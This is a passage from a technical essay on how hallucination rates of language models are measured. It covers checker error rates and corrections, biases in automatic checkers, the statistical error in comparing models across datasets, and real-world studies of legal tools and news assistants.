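Out of 1,000 ExpertQA claims, 200 would be unsupported and 800 supported. GPT-4-turbo would flag 106 of the unsupported claims (53%) and wrongly flag 256 of the supported ones (32%), for a total of 362 and a reported rate of unsupported claims of 36%. Bespoke-7B would flag 134 unsupported and 376 supported claims, for a reported rate of 51%.

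| Checker | True rate | Reported on ExpertQA | Reported on LFQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| Bespoke-7B | 20% | 51% | 22% |

The model is equally reliable on both datasets, but one checker scores it 16 points lower on ExpertQA and the other scores it 29 points lower. GPT-4-turbo gets the LFQA rate right only because the 54 unsupported claims it misses nearly cancel out the 56 supported claims it wrongly flags.

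The checker's errors also make differences between models look smaller than they are. With these error rates, GPT-4-turbo would mark 32% of claims on ExpertQA as unsupported for a model with no unsupported claims, and 53% for a model whose claims were all unsupported. A true improvement of 10 points would look like about 2.

### Correcting the reported rate

If both error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards to the true rate. Let p be the true share of unsupported claims and q the share that the checker flags. The flagged claims are the unsupported ones it catches plus the supported ones it wrongly rejects:

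q = p × TNR + (1 − p) × (1 − TPR)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

q = (1 − TPR) + p × (TPR + TNR − 1)

and therefore

p = (q − (1 − TPR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For GPT-4-turbo on ExpertQA, this is (0.362 − 0.32) / 0.21, which recovers the true 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction, developed in 1978 for medical screening tests. The paper shows that the correction still works when the share of wrong answers differs between the labelled data and the test data, as long as the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same.

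That condition does not hold between ExpertQA and LFQA. Correcting GPT-4-turbo's ExpertQA result with its LFQA error rates gives (0.362 − 0.07) / 0.66, or 44%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 36%. The same mistake changes Bespoke-7B's result from 51% to 61%. Correcting GPT-4-turbo's LFQA result with its ExpertQA error rates gives a rate below zero.

A checker's errors depend on which system wrote the answer as well as on the dataset, so even error rates from the right dataset may not be enough. If GPT-4-turbo had the same error rates on every system's ExpertQA answers, all its reported rates would lie between 32% and 53%, but four of the six fall outside that range. It reported 10% for a system whose human rate was 20%, and 62% for one whose human rate was 27%. The formula would turn the 10% into a negative rate and the 62% into a rate above 100%.

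Checker error alone is a poor explanation for the gap between GPT-5's hallucination rates on LongFact and HalluHard. OpenAI's rate for its best GPT-5 models on LongFact is about 1%. If OpenAI's checker never rejected a true claim but missed half of the false ones, the equation would give a true rate of 2%. For the true rate to be 50%, slightly below GPT-5's lowest claim-level rate on HalluHard, the checker would have to miss 98% of false claims.

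### Paraphrases and long documents

The error rates change partly because checkers rely too much on shared wording. Suppose a document states that a bridge opened in 1932 and carries eight lanes of traffic. A claim that copies this sentence but changes the year to 1923 is wrong, though nearly all its words match. The claim that drivers have been able to cross since the early 1930s is supported but shares almost no phrases with the document.

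Godbole and Jia measured word overlap with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document. When the overlap was high, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers. When it was low, they rejected more of the supported claims. A dataset that encourages copying will therefore tend to make models look more grounded than one that requires inference. The same bias could exaggerate the benefit of beam search in Stolfo's study, since answers generated with beam search repeated more of the documents word for word.

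Long documents cause a second problem because some checkers can read only a few hundred words at a time. These checkers split the document into chunks and accept a claim if any single chunk supports it. They may therefore reject a claim that combines facts from different chunks, as can happen with TRUE's one-document rule.

To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-7B on whole documents and again on chunks of 500 tokens. On documents longer than 500 words, chunking reduced the share of claims the checker accepted by about 6 points on average, but the drop varied widely by dataset. On WiCE, whose claims come from Wikipedia, the TPR fell from 84% to 63%, while on RAGTruth's web questions it fell only from 86% to 85%. Chunking also helped the checker catch more unsupported claims, so its balanced accuracy occasionally rose slightly. Even then, the lower acceptance rate on chunked documents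 would skew a comparison of hallucination rates between short and long documents.

False alarms on single sentences also add up when the whole answer is scored, just as real errors do. In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) found that Bespoke-7B correctly judged 97% of short texts from one dataset but only 51% of summaries of government reports. Patronus Lynx, which reads the whole text at once, did better on the summaries (94%) than on the short texts (75%).

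Emery and colleagues added irrelevant passages only to the supported examples, which could cause extra false alarms and may explain part of that result. They also work for a company that makes one of the tested checkers.

### Rankings hold up better than rates

A biased checker can still rank systems correctly if its bias is similar for all of them. Godbole and Jia tested this on the eight datasets with at least six systems. For each pair of systems, they compared the checker with the human labels on whether the difference was statistically significant. GPT-4-turbo got 26% of pairs wrong on average and Bespoke-7B got 20% wrong, but neither reversed a difference that was significant in the human labels. The weaker MiniCheck-RoBERTa reversed one, on RAGTruth's web questions.

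The mistakes depend heavily on how much the systems differ. On LFQA, where the rates from human labels range from 7% to 79%, Bespoke-7B classified all 15 pairs of systems correctly. On TofuEval-MediaSum, no two systems differed significantly by human labels, but GPT-4-turbo found a significant difference in 5 of the 15 pairs.

An automatic checker can show a large difference between two systems where human labels show a small one in the opposite direction. On ExpertQA, annotators found 17% of Bing Chat's claims unsupported, compared with 20% for a GPT-4 system that, judging by its label, read retrieved documents before answering. With GPT-4-turbo as the checker, the figures were 34% and 10%. This does not count as a reversal because the human difference was not significant, but the automatic scores make Bing Chat look more than three times worse.

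Across six datasets, Kendall's tau between the checker's ranking of systems and the human ranking averaged 0.84 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.67 for Bespoke-7B. Bespoke-7B's tau was only 0.47 on both ExpertQA and the web questions. These averages are rough because each dataset has only six systems, so swapping two neighboring systems in a ranking changes tau by 0.13.

### Metrics that disagree about model size

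The choice of checker can also change the apparent effect of model size. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several hallucination metrics on four datasets, using 37 models from five families. None of the datasets tests long-form answers. FaithDial and Begin contain single conversation turns, TruthfulQA has short answers, and the parts of HaluEval used in the study contain dialogue turns and short answers. The percentages and scores may not carry over to longer texts, but the disagreements between the metrics are still informative.

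The metric Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue to recognize replies that their source does not support. Its agreement with human labels was 0.83 on one part of Begin but 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues, where guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4 was steadier, with 0.77 and 0.74. Validating Critic only on Begin would have given a researcher false confidence in its results on HaluEval, even though both tests consist of dialogue.

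The mix of labels also made some metrics look better than they were. On two parts of Begin, two of the metrics classified every reply as a hallucination. Most of those replies were hallucinations, so these two metrics usually agreed with the better ones, even though they did not separate hallucinated replies from the rest.

As models grew, Critic's scores moved in different directions on TruthfulQA and FaithDial. On TruthfulQA, K-BertScore, which measures how similar an answer is in meaning to the source text, also showed a different trend with model size than Critic and GPT-4 did. Whether a study finds that larger models hallucinate less could therefore depend on which of these metrics it uses.

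Refusals caused part of the disagreement. Gemma models often declined to answer. K-BertScore gave these refusals low scores because they have little in common with the source text, while Critic and GPT-4 gave them high scores because they contain no unsupported claims. Refusals therefore affect the checkers' scores as well as the choice of denominator.

### Difficult cases and artificial errors

A checker's measured accuracy depends on the examples in the test. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label 660 summaries written by ten models. Most of the summaries were chosen because five popular checkers disagreed about them. The best checker reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, while guessing would score 50%.

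This result is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary summaries, because the selection necessarily lowers the checkers' accuracy. If five checkers split three to two on a summary, at least two of them must be wrong. But MiniCheck models were not used in the selection and still scored only 50% to 55%, so the summaries seem difficult in general.

People found them difficult too, and agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance before they discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues eventually used separate labels for unwanted, questionable and benign hallucinations, where a benign one adds something true or reasonable that the source does not contain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with a rate of 49%, and joint seventh when all three kinds counted, with 84%. Better checkers would not settle which ranking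 is right, because the two rankings measure different things.

Ranking the models by unwanted hallucinations still gave an order close to that of Vectara's automatic leaderboard, with a tau of 0.78. The leaderboard includes many easier summaries, and its checker can apparently rank models fairly well even if it is unreliable on the hardest summaries.

Other tests are too easy because their errors are artificial. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on HaluEval's questions, where a model was asked to write wrong answers, and on datasets of errors that models made without being asked to. The table gives F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught.

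| Checker | HaluEval (artificial) | RAGTruth questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained on each dataset | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |

The trained checker is almost perfect on the artificial errors, but it is barely better than the prompted model on RAGTruth and slightly worse on TRIVIA+. It probably learned to recognize how a model writes when asked to make errors.

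The datasets also differ in how common hallucinations are. Half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinations, compared with 29% in RAGTruth, and F1 tends to be lower when hallucinations are rarer. A checker that flagged everything would score 0.67 on HaluEval and 0.45 on RAGTruth. TRIVIA+ also has much longer source texts, and the trained checker's F1 on it falls from 0.73 on the shortest texts to 0.50 on the longest. Artificial errors are not easy for every checker, since Critic failed on HaluEval. Still, near-perfect results on artificial errors are a poor reason to trust a checker's hallucination rates for real answers.

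A checker can also score too high if another model supplied the labels. For one version of the Claude judge, F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.69 against human labels and 0.93 against labels from a language model. Human labels are imperfect too. Individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time after training, which is why Chen and colleagues collected several votes per sentence.

### Newer checkers

Most of these checkers are old, and newer ones have improved, so they may cause fewer problems. Prompted models did worse than trained checkers in earlier work on RAGTruth, but they were competitive in Chen and colleagues' tests. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) gives a stronger example. It found that GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions and missed under 0.5% of the wrong answers.

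These numbers imply that about nine in ten of the judge's mistakes, or more, were correct answers marked as wrong. If half of the answers were correct, the judge would have rejected about 9% of the correct ones. Such a judge would report an error rate of about 11% for a model that is wrong only 2% of the time. Agreement of 95% is therefore excellent for finding errors but not good enough to measure a very low error rate. TruthfulQA's short answers are also easier to judge than a page of connected claims, and the study describes the figure as specific to that dataset.

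Harder tests still separate current checkers clearly. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into texts and asked 14 models to find them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 84% accurate, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. The main test gave the models no source document, so it measured their knowledge as well as their ability to check. Training a model on such examples helped it recognize particular kinds of error, but did not reliably help on other data.

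Clearer instructions can also help. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, 2026) compared seven language-model judges with human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers from three question sets. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge about correctness instead of faithfulness to a reference improved agreement and reduced the excess of false alarms. Some apparent checker error therefore comes from instructions that ask about something other than what the labels record.

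### Calibration on local labels

The other reply is that evaluators can label some answers from their own dataset and adjust the checker. Godbole and Jia tried this with Bespoke-7B on RAGTruth. They adjusted the checker using one system's labelled claims, then measured how far the reported rates for the other five systems were from the human rates. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with each system taking a turn as the labelled one.

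| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Correction formula | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Web questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Yelp business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

Adjusting the cut-off worked on all four parts. Bespoke-7B scores each claim and normally flags those below 0.5. Godbole and Jia moved this cut-off until the share of flagged claims matched the human rate for the labelled system. The cut-off that maximized balanced accuracy was better for sorting claims but made the reported rates less accurate on every part.

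The formula made the estimates worse on three parts, mainly when the labelled system made few unsupported claims. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries were unsupported, which left hardly any examples for measuring the TNR. Corrections based on that system were off by 66 points on average. With labels for claims by Llama-2-13B, which made more unsupported claims, the correction reduced the average error from 3.5 points to 1.8.

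Labels for one model's answers can also mislead a comparison with another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading its answers. A different method, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

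The number of human labels needed depends on the checker's accuracy. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and catches 70% of wrong ones needs about 200 labelled answers for a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. A checker with GPT-4-turbo's error rates on ExpertQA needs far more. With 200 labelled claims, 40 of them unsupported, the rate corrected for the checker's errors would have a margin of error of about 31 points. Estimating the rate from those 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 6 points.

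## Whether results carry over to new questions and real use

Most people read a benchmark to find out which model will make fewer unsupported claims on their own questions. The result always has some error, and adding more questions to the benchmark reduces only part of it.

### The error in comparing two models

A simple statistical model treats the score on one prompt as a sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + dataset effect + interaction + prompt noise

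The model effect is how far a model is above or below average across all datasets, and the dataset effect is how easy the dataset is for all models. The interaction is a model's extra advantage or disadvantage on one dataset, such as GPT-4o's on ShareGPT. Prompt noise is the variation from one prompt to the next. Let a be the standard deviation of the interaction and b the standard deviation of the prompt noise, both in percentage points.

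Suppose two models each answer n prompts from each of D datasets, and an evaluator subtracts one model's average score from the other's.

1. The overall mean and the dataset effects are the same for both models, so they cancel.
2. Each model's average includes the mean of D interactions, with variance a²/D, and the mean of Dn prompt noises, with variance b²/(Dn).
3. When two independent quantities are subtracted, their variances add. Each term therefore appears twice:

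variance of the difference = 2a²/D + 2b²/(Dn)

The standard error is the square root of this. The number of prompts per dataset, n, appears only in the second term, so a bigger dataset reduces the noise but does not change the interaction.

The table uses illustrative values of a = 7 and b = 30. The value of b is realistic for answers marked right or wrong when 10% are wrong, since √(0.1 × 0.9) is 0.3, or 30 points. Each column gives the standard error, in points, for a different use of the result.

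| Test | New prompts from the same datasets | Average over all uses of interest | One particular new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset of 50 prompts | 6.0 | 11.6 | 15.2 |
| One dataset of 5,000 prompts | 0.6 | 9.9 | 14.0 |
| Six datasets of 50 prompts | 2.4 | 4.7 | 11.0 |

The middle column comes from the formula. The left column leaves out the interaction because the datasets stay the same, and the right column adds another 2a² for the new use's interaction.

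Increasing the number of prompts from one dataset from 50 to 5,000 lowers the middle figure for the standard error only from 11.6 to 9.9 points. Adding five more small datasets instead lowers it to 4.7. A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so even with 5,000 prompts, a lead of less than 19 points on one dataset might not hold on average across other uses.

The right column is probably the most relevant for a company with a single application. If one model leads by 10 points on the average of six datasets, the other model still has roughly an 18% chance of being better for that application.

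### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula treats datasets as a random sample of the uses that matter, which they rarely are. Researchers choose questions they can check, often ones about topics with a Wikipedia page or ones that earlier models got wrong. Adding more datasets of the same kind does not remove that bias, and each one adds less information than an independent dataset would. If half of the interaction variance were shared by all six datasets, the standard error would be 7.9 points instead of 4.7.

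It also treats prompts as independent, though three turns of one conversation are related. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for this and for paired comparisons, in which the evaluator subtracts the two models' scores on each question before averaging. Pairing removes the difficulty that a question has for both models, so it reduces b but not a.

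*Beyond the Singular* (2025) separates two sources of prompt noise, the variation between prompts and the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Collecting more answers to each prompt reduces only the second. In tests on a programming benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same task, so for some models repetition would remove very little of the noise.

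No single value of b suits every dataset. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared MT-Bench, a set of varied chatbot questions, with MindEval, which simulates therapy sessions. The variance between MindEval's scenarios was 10 to 100 times smaller than between MT-Bench's questions, because the scenarios all use the same grading criteria with different user profiles.

### Published work on evaluation error

Generalizability theory, from educational testing, uses this kind of calculation to estimate how well a score would hold under other acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes relative error, which can change the order of the things being scored, from absolute error, which also includes anything that shifts all the scores together. The formula above gives relative error, because the dataset effect cancels when two models are compared on the same dataset. It does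 not cancel in a single model's score. If that effect had a standard deviation of 15 points, one model's score from one dataset of 50 prompts would have a standard error of 17 points, compared with 11.6 for a difference between two models.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies the theory to benchmarks in which a language model grades answers from 0 to 5, using 42 systems and nine judge models. Some judges favor particular systems, and the resulting error shrinks only with more judges, just as the error from the interaction here shrinks only with more datasets. With one judge and unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was still 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the question set, which is larger than the median of 60 published improvements (0.28 points).

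Those figures come from benchmarks that grade overall quality, and the panel included a deliberately weak judge that increased the disagreement, so they do not apply directly to hallucination rates. But they support the form of the equation and show that it lacks a term for the checker's bias toward some models over others. If that bias has a standard deviation of c points across models, using the same checker on every dataset adds 2c² to the variance. With c = 5, the standard error for six datasets rises from 4.7 to 8.5 points.

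Some standard methods leave out the interaction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a statistical model with one term for each group of related questions. This term is the same for every language model, so it cancels in a comparison, and the calculation will understate the error if one language model is unusually good at one group. Miller's clustered formula for paired differences captures the interaction when the groups are datasets, but it needs several datasets. With only one, it wrongly gives an error of zero.

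Reported standard errors may be too small even without this problem. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that those in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% smaller than they should be.

### Subjects from real conversations

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, tested models on subjects that real users had brought up. They extracted 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from a million chatbot conversations, then asked 15 models to say in a paragraph what they knew about each one. They used FActScore to check the answers automatically against web pages found with Google.

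These are the results for the five models with the highest overall share of supported facts. The last two columns cover only the 5,891 subjects that all five models answered.

| Model | Subjects answered | Supported facts, all answers | Supported facts, shared subjects | Answers with every fact supported, shared subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6% | 93.4% | 93.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 92.3% | 95.1% | 39.7% |
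| Claude 3 Opus | 84.2% | 92.1% | 93.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.9% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39.0% |

Haiku ranks first when each model is scored on the subjects it answered, but GPT-4o ranks first on the subjects that all the models answered, and GPT-3.5 rises from fifth to a tie for second. Haiku's lead therefore came from declining harder subjects, which users may want but which doesn't show that it has more knowledge.

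Errors also seem to be concentrated in some of GPT-4o's answers. Its answers averaged about 27 facts. If each fact had an independent 95.1% chance of support, about 26% of the answers would contain no unsupported facts. The actual share, shown in the last column, was 40%, so the independence calculation overstates the effect of length here.

About 52% of the subjects had no Wikipedia page among their sources. All eight models that Zhao and colleagues compared on this point, including those with web search, gave fewer fully supported answers about those subjects, and the two GPT models had the largest drops. Thinner evidence could explain part of the drop, as it could for obscure people in the FActScore biographies. Zhao and colleagues also removed subjects with no usable web page, so the test leaves out the most obscure things that users asked about.

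In a review of the flagged facts for 50 subjects, 19% to 27% of those facts were not real mistakes, depending on the model. These false flags make the unsupported rates look too high, but the review did not cover errors the checker missed.

The results by subject area allow a rough estimate of a. Across all 15 models and the five largest areas, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 3 points, including any noise. Much of it comes from questions about people, where 59% of Mistral-7B's facts were supported, compared with 94% of Haiku's. On computing, the figures were 86% and 94%. With a = 3, one dataset of 5,000 prompts would have a standard error of 4.3 points instead of 9.9. But the areas share one question template and one checker, so a is probably larger across different tasks.

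GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral-7B rank in the same order on WildHallucinations as in Song and colleagues' average over six domains. On ShareGPT, however, Mistral-7B scored highest of the four. WildHallucinations takes only its subjects from users and asks the same question about each, whereas ShareGPT also uses their requests. The ranking may therefore carry over more easily to the subjects users ask about than to the requests they make, but 50 ShareGPT prompts are too few to establish this.

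### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial products that search legal databases before answering. They used 202 questions and copied 40 word for word from an existing legal benchmark and a bar exam course. They wrote or adapted the rest to represent legal research, and registered the questions publicly before the tests so that nobody could choose them based on the results. The questions did not come from a sample of lawyers' searches.

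People with legal expertise graded every answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what the answer said. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked citations for their key points. A separate grader reviewed 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed on 85%.

| Tool | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Average words |
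|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | About 17% | 18% | About 21% | 219 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 18% | 62% | Nearly half | 175 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | About 33% | 25% | About 45% | 350 |

Ask Practical Law AI appears to hallucinate about as often as Lexis+ AI when the rate is calculated over all questions, but about as often as Westlaw's tool when only complete answers are counted. It searches a smaller library of articles, which helps explain why it leaves so many questions unanswered.

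Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's longer answers give it more chances to err. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350 words, as Westlaw does, instead of 219, with the same risk per word, its hallucination rate for complete answers would rise from about 21% to 31%. By that rough calculation, length accounts for about two fifths of the gap between the two tools.

None of the benchmarks discussed here ranks these three products, so we can't check whether a benchmark would put them in the same order as this test. Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4, but a benchmark score for GPT-4 doesn't measure Westlaw's database or search system. GPT-4 without search hallucinated more than any of the products. Vendors can also change the products without telling users, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

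### News questions in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organizers chose ones that most of the broadcasters had published something about. Each prompt also told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

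Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. They found significant issues, defined as those that could materially mislead a reader or had a similarly serious effect, in 45% of the answers.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Missing context | Quotes, among answers with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 11% |
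| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% | 20% |

Gemini performed by far the worst overall but had the fewest significant issues with factual accuracy. Its main problem was sourcing, such as attributing claims to a broadcaster while linking to somebody else's page or to nothing. The 76% is therefore not the rate at which Gemini made false statements, although its sourcing errors would count heavily against it on a test such as HalluHard, where a claim fails if its citation does.

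The result is less precise than it looks, because each assistant's roughly 675 answers covered only 30 questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If answers to the same question had a correlation of only 0.05, the 675 answers would give about as much precision as 325 independent ones. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the 40-point gap between Gemini and ChatGPT on significant issues of any kind, but Gemini's 6-point lead on factual accuracy is much less certain.

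The share of answers with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Differences in language, available sources and the journalists' strictness could all contribute, and the study cannot separate their effects.

Only two of the four assistants had a publicly named model (GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini), so at most one pair of assistants could be matched to a benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash later came second of 15 models on FACTS Grounding and last on FACTS Search. Neither rank would have led a reader to expect Gemini to have both the best factual accuracy and the worst sourcing. Benchmarks of the underlying models also leave out the search systems and instructions that the assistants add.

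### The same questions every day

A single test can also mislead because a chatbot may do better on some days than on others. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

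The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Ten weeks of daily testing would give up to 1,540 answers per chatbot, but all to the same 22 questions. This design is good for measuring change over time but weak for estimating how often a chatbot is wrong in general. Full Fact's summary describes kinds of failure but doesn't rank the chatbots, so it can't be compared with a benchmark's ranking.

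Other tests from the same year gave different impressions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes an earlier trial in which chatbots made dozens of major errors on false claims. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Much of the difference between the two tests may come from the false claims each one used. The search summaries' weaker performance is also a reason not to assume that a chatbot's result applies to another product, even one from the same company.

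### What a report needs to state

Many papers omit the information needed to judge how widely a result applies. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, only 17% to 20% reported whether the evaluation was run more than once, and 46% to 67% reported any uncertainty. The ranges reflect different ways of coding the papers.

The table shows what a sufficient report could look like for an invented test of a medical chatbot.

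| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset version and sampling | Version 2, with 300 questions drawn at random from a clinic's search log in March |
| System and date | Free version of the product, web search on, tested April 2–4 |
| Evidence source | Up to ten web pages per claim, saved on the day of the test |
| Unit | 6% of claims unsupported; 38% of answers with at least one |
| Refusals | 21 of 300, left out of both rates |
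| Answer length | Median of 14 claims |
| Checker validation | Doctors labelled 1,000 claims from these answers; the checker accepted 97% of supported claims and caught 81% of unsupported ones |
| Results per dataset | Separate rates for medication, symptoms and insurance questions, with margins of error |

With these details, a reader can correct for the checker's errors, which lowers the claim-level rate from 6% to about 4%. A hospital whose patients ask mostly about medication can use the medication row alone, and a researcher who counts refusals differently can recalculate the rates.

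The Open Data Institute scored 11 models on questions from UK citizens about public services and reported factuality, refusals and answer length separately.

### One average or separate scores

The best argument for a single average is that it is less noisy. In the example above, averaging six small datasets cut the standard error from 11.6 to 4.7 points. An average also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only the dataset on which its model leads. Models that do well in one domain tend to do well in others, so a large lead on a broad average is useful to someone who does not yet know what they will use the model for.

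The main objection to averaging is that it requires choosing weights, and equal weights are also a choice. In the EBU study, a reader who cared only about factual accuracy and sourcing would prefer Gemini to ChatGPT if they gave accuracy more than 89% of the weight, and ChatGPT otherwise. No statistical method can determine the right weight for that reader. Averaging claim-level rates with response-level rates is even harder to defend, because the result is neither a share of claims nor a share of responses.

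A reader whose use closely matches one of the tested datasets can use the formula to choose between that dataset's own score and the average over all D datasets. The dataset's own score has a variance of 2b²/n. The average has less noise but leaves out the interaction, so its variance is 2a²(1 − 1/D) + 2b²/(Dn). The two variances are equal when n = b²/a², whatever the number of datasets. The average has the lower variance when n is smaller than this, and the dataset's own score does when n is larger.

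With a = 7 and b = 30, that is about 18 prompts per dataset. With fewer prompts, the average is the better guide even to that one use. With more, the separate score is better, and at 50 prompts its standard error is 6.0 points, compared with 9.4 for the average of six. If a is only 3, as between subject areas in WildHallucinations, the average remains the better guide up to 100 prompts. Averaging therefore makes most sense when the datasets are small and test similar things.
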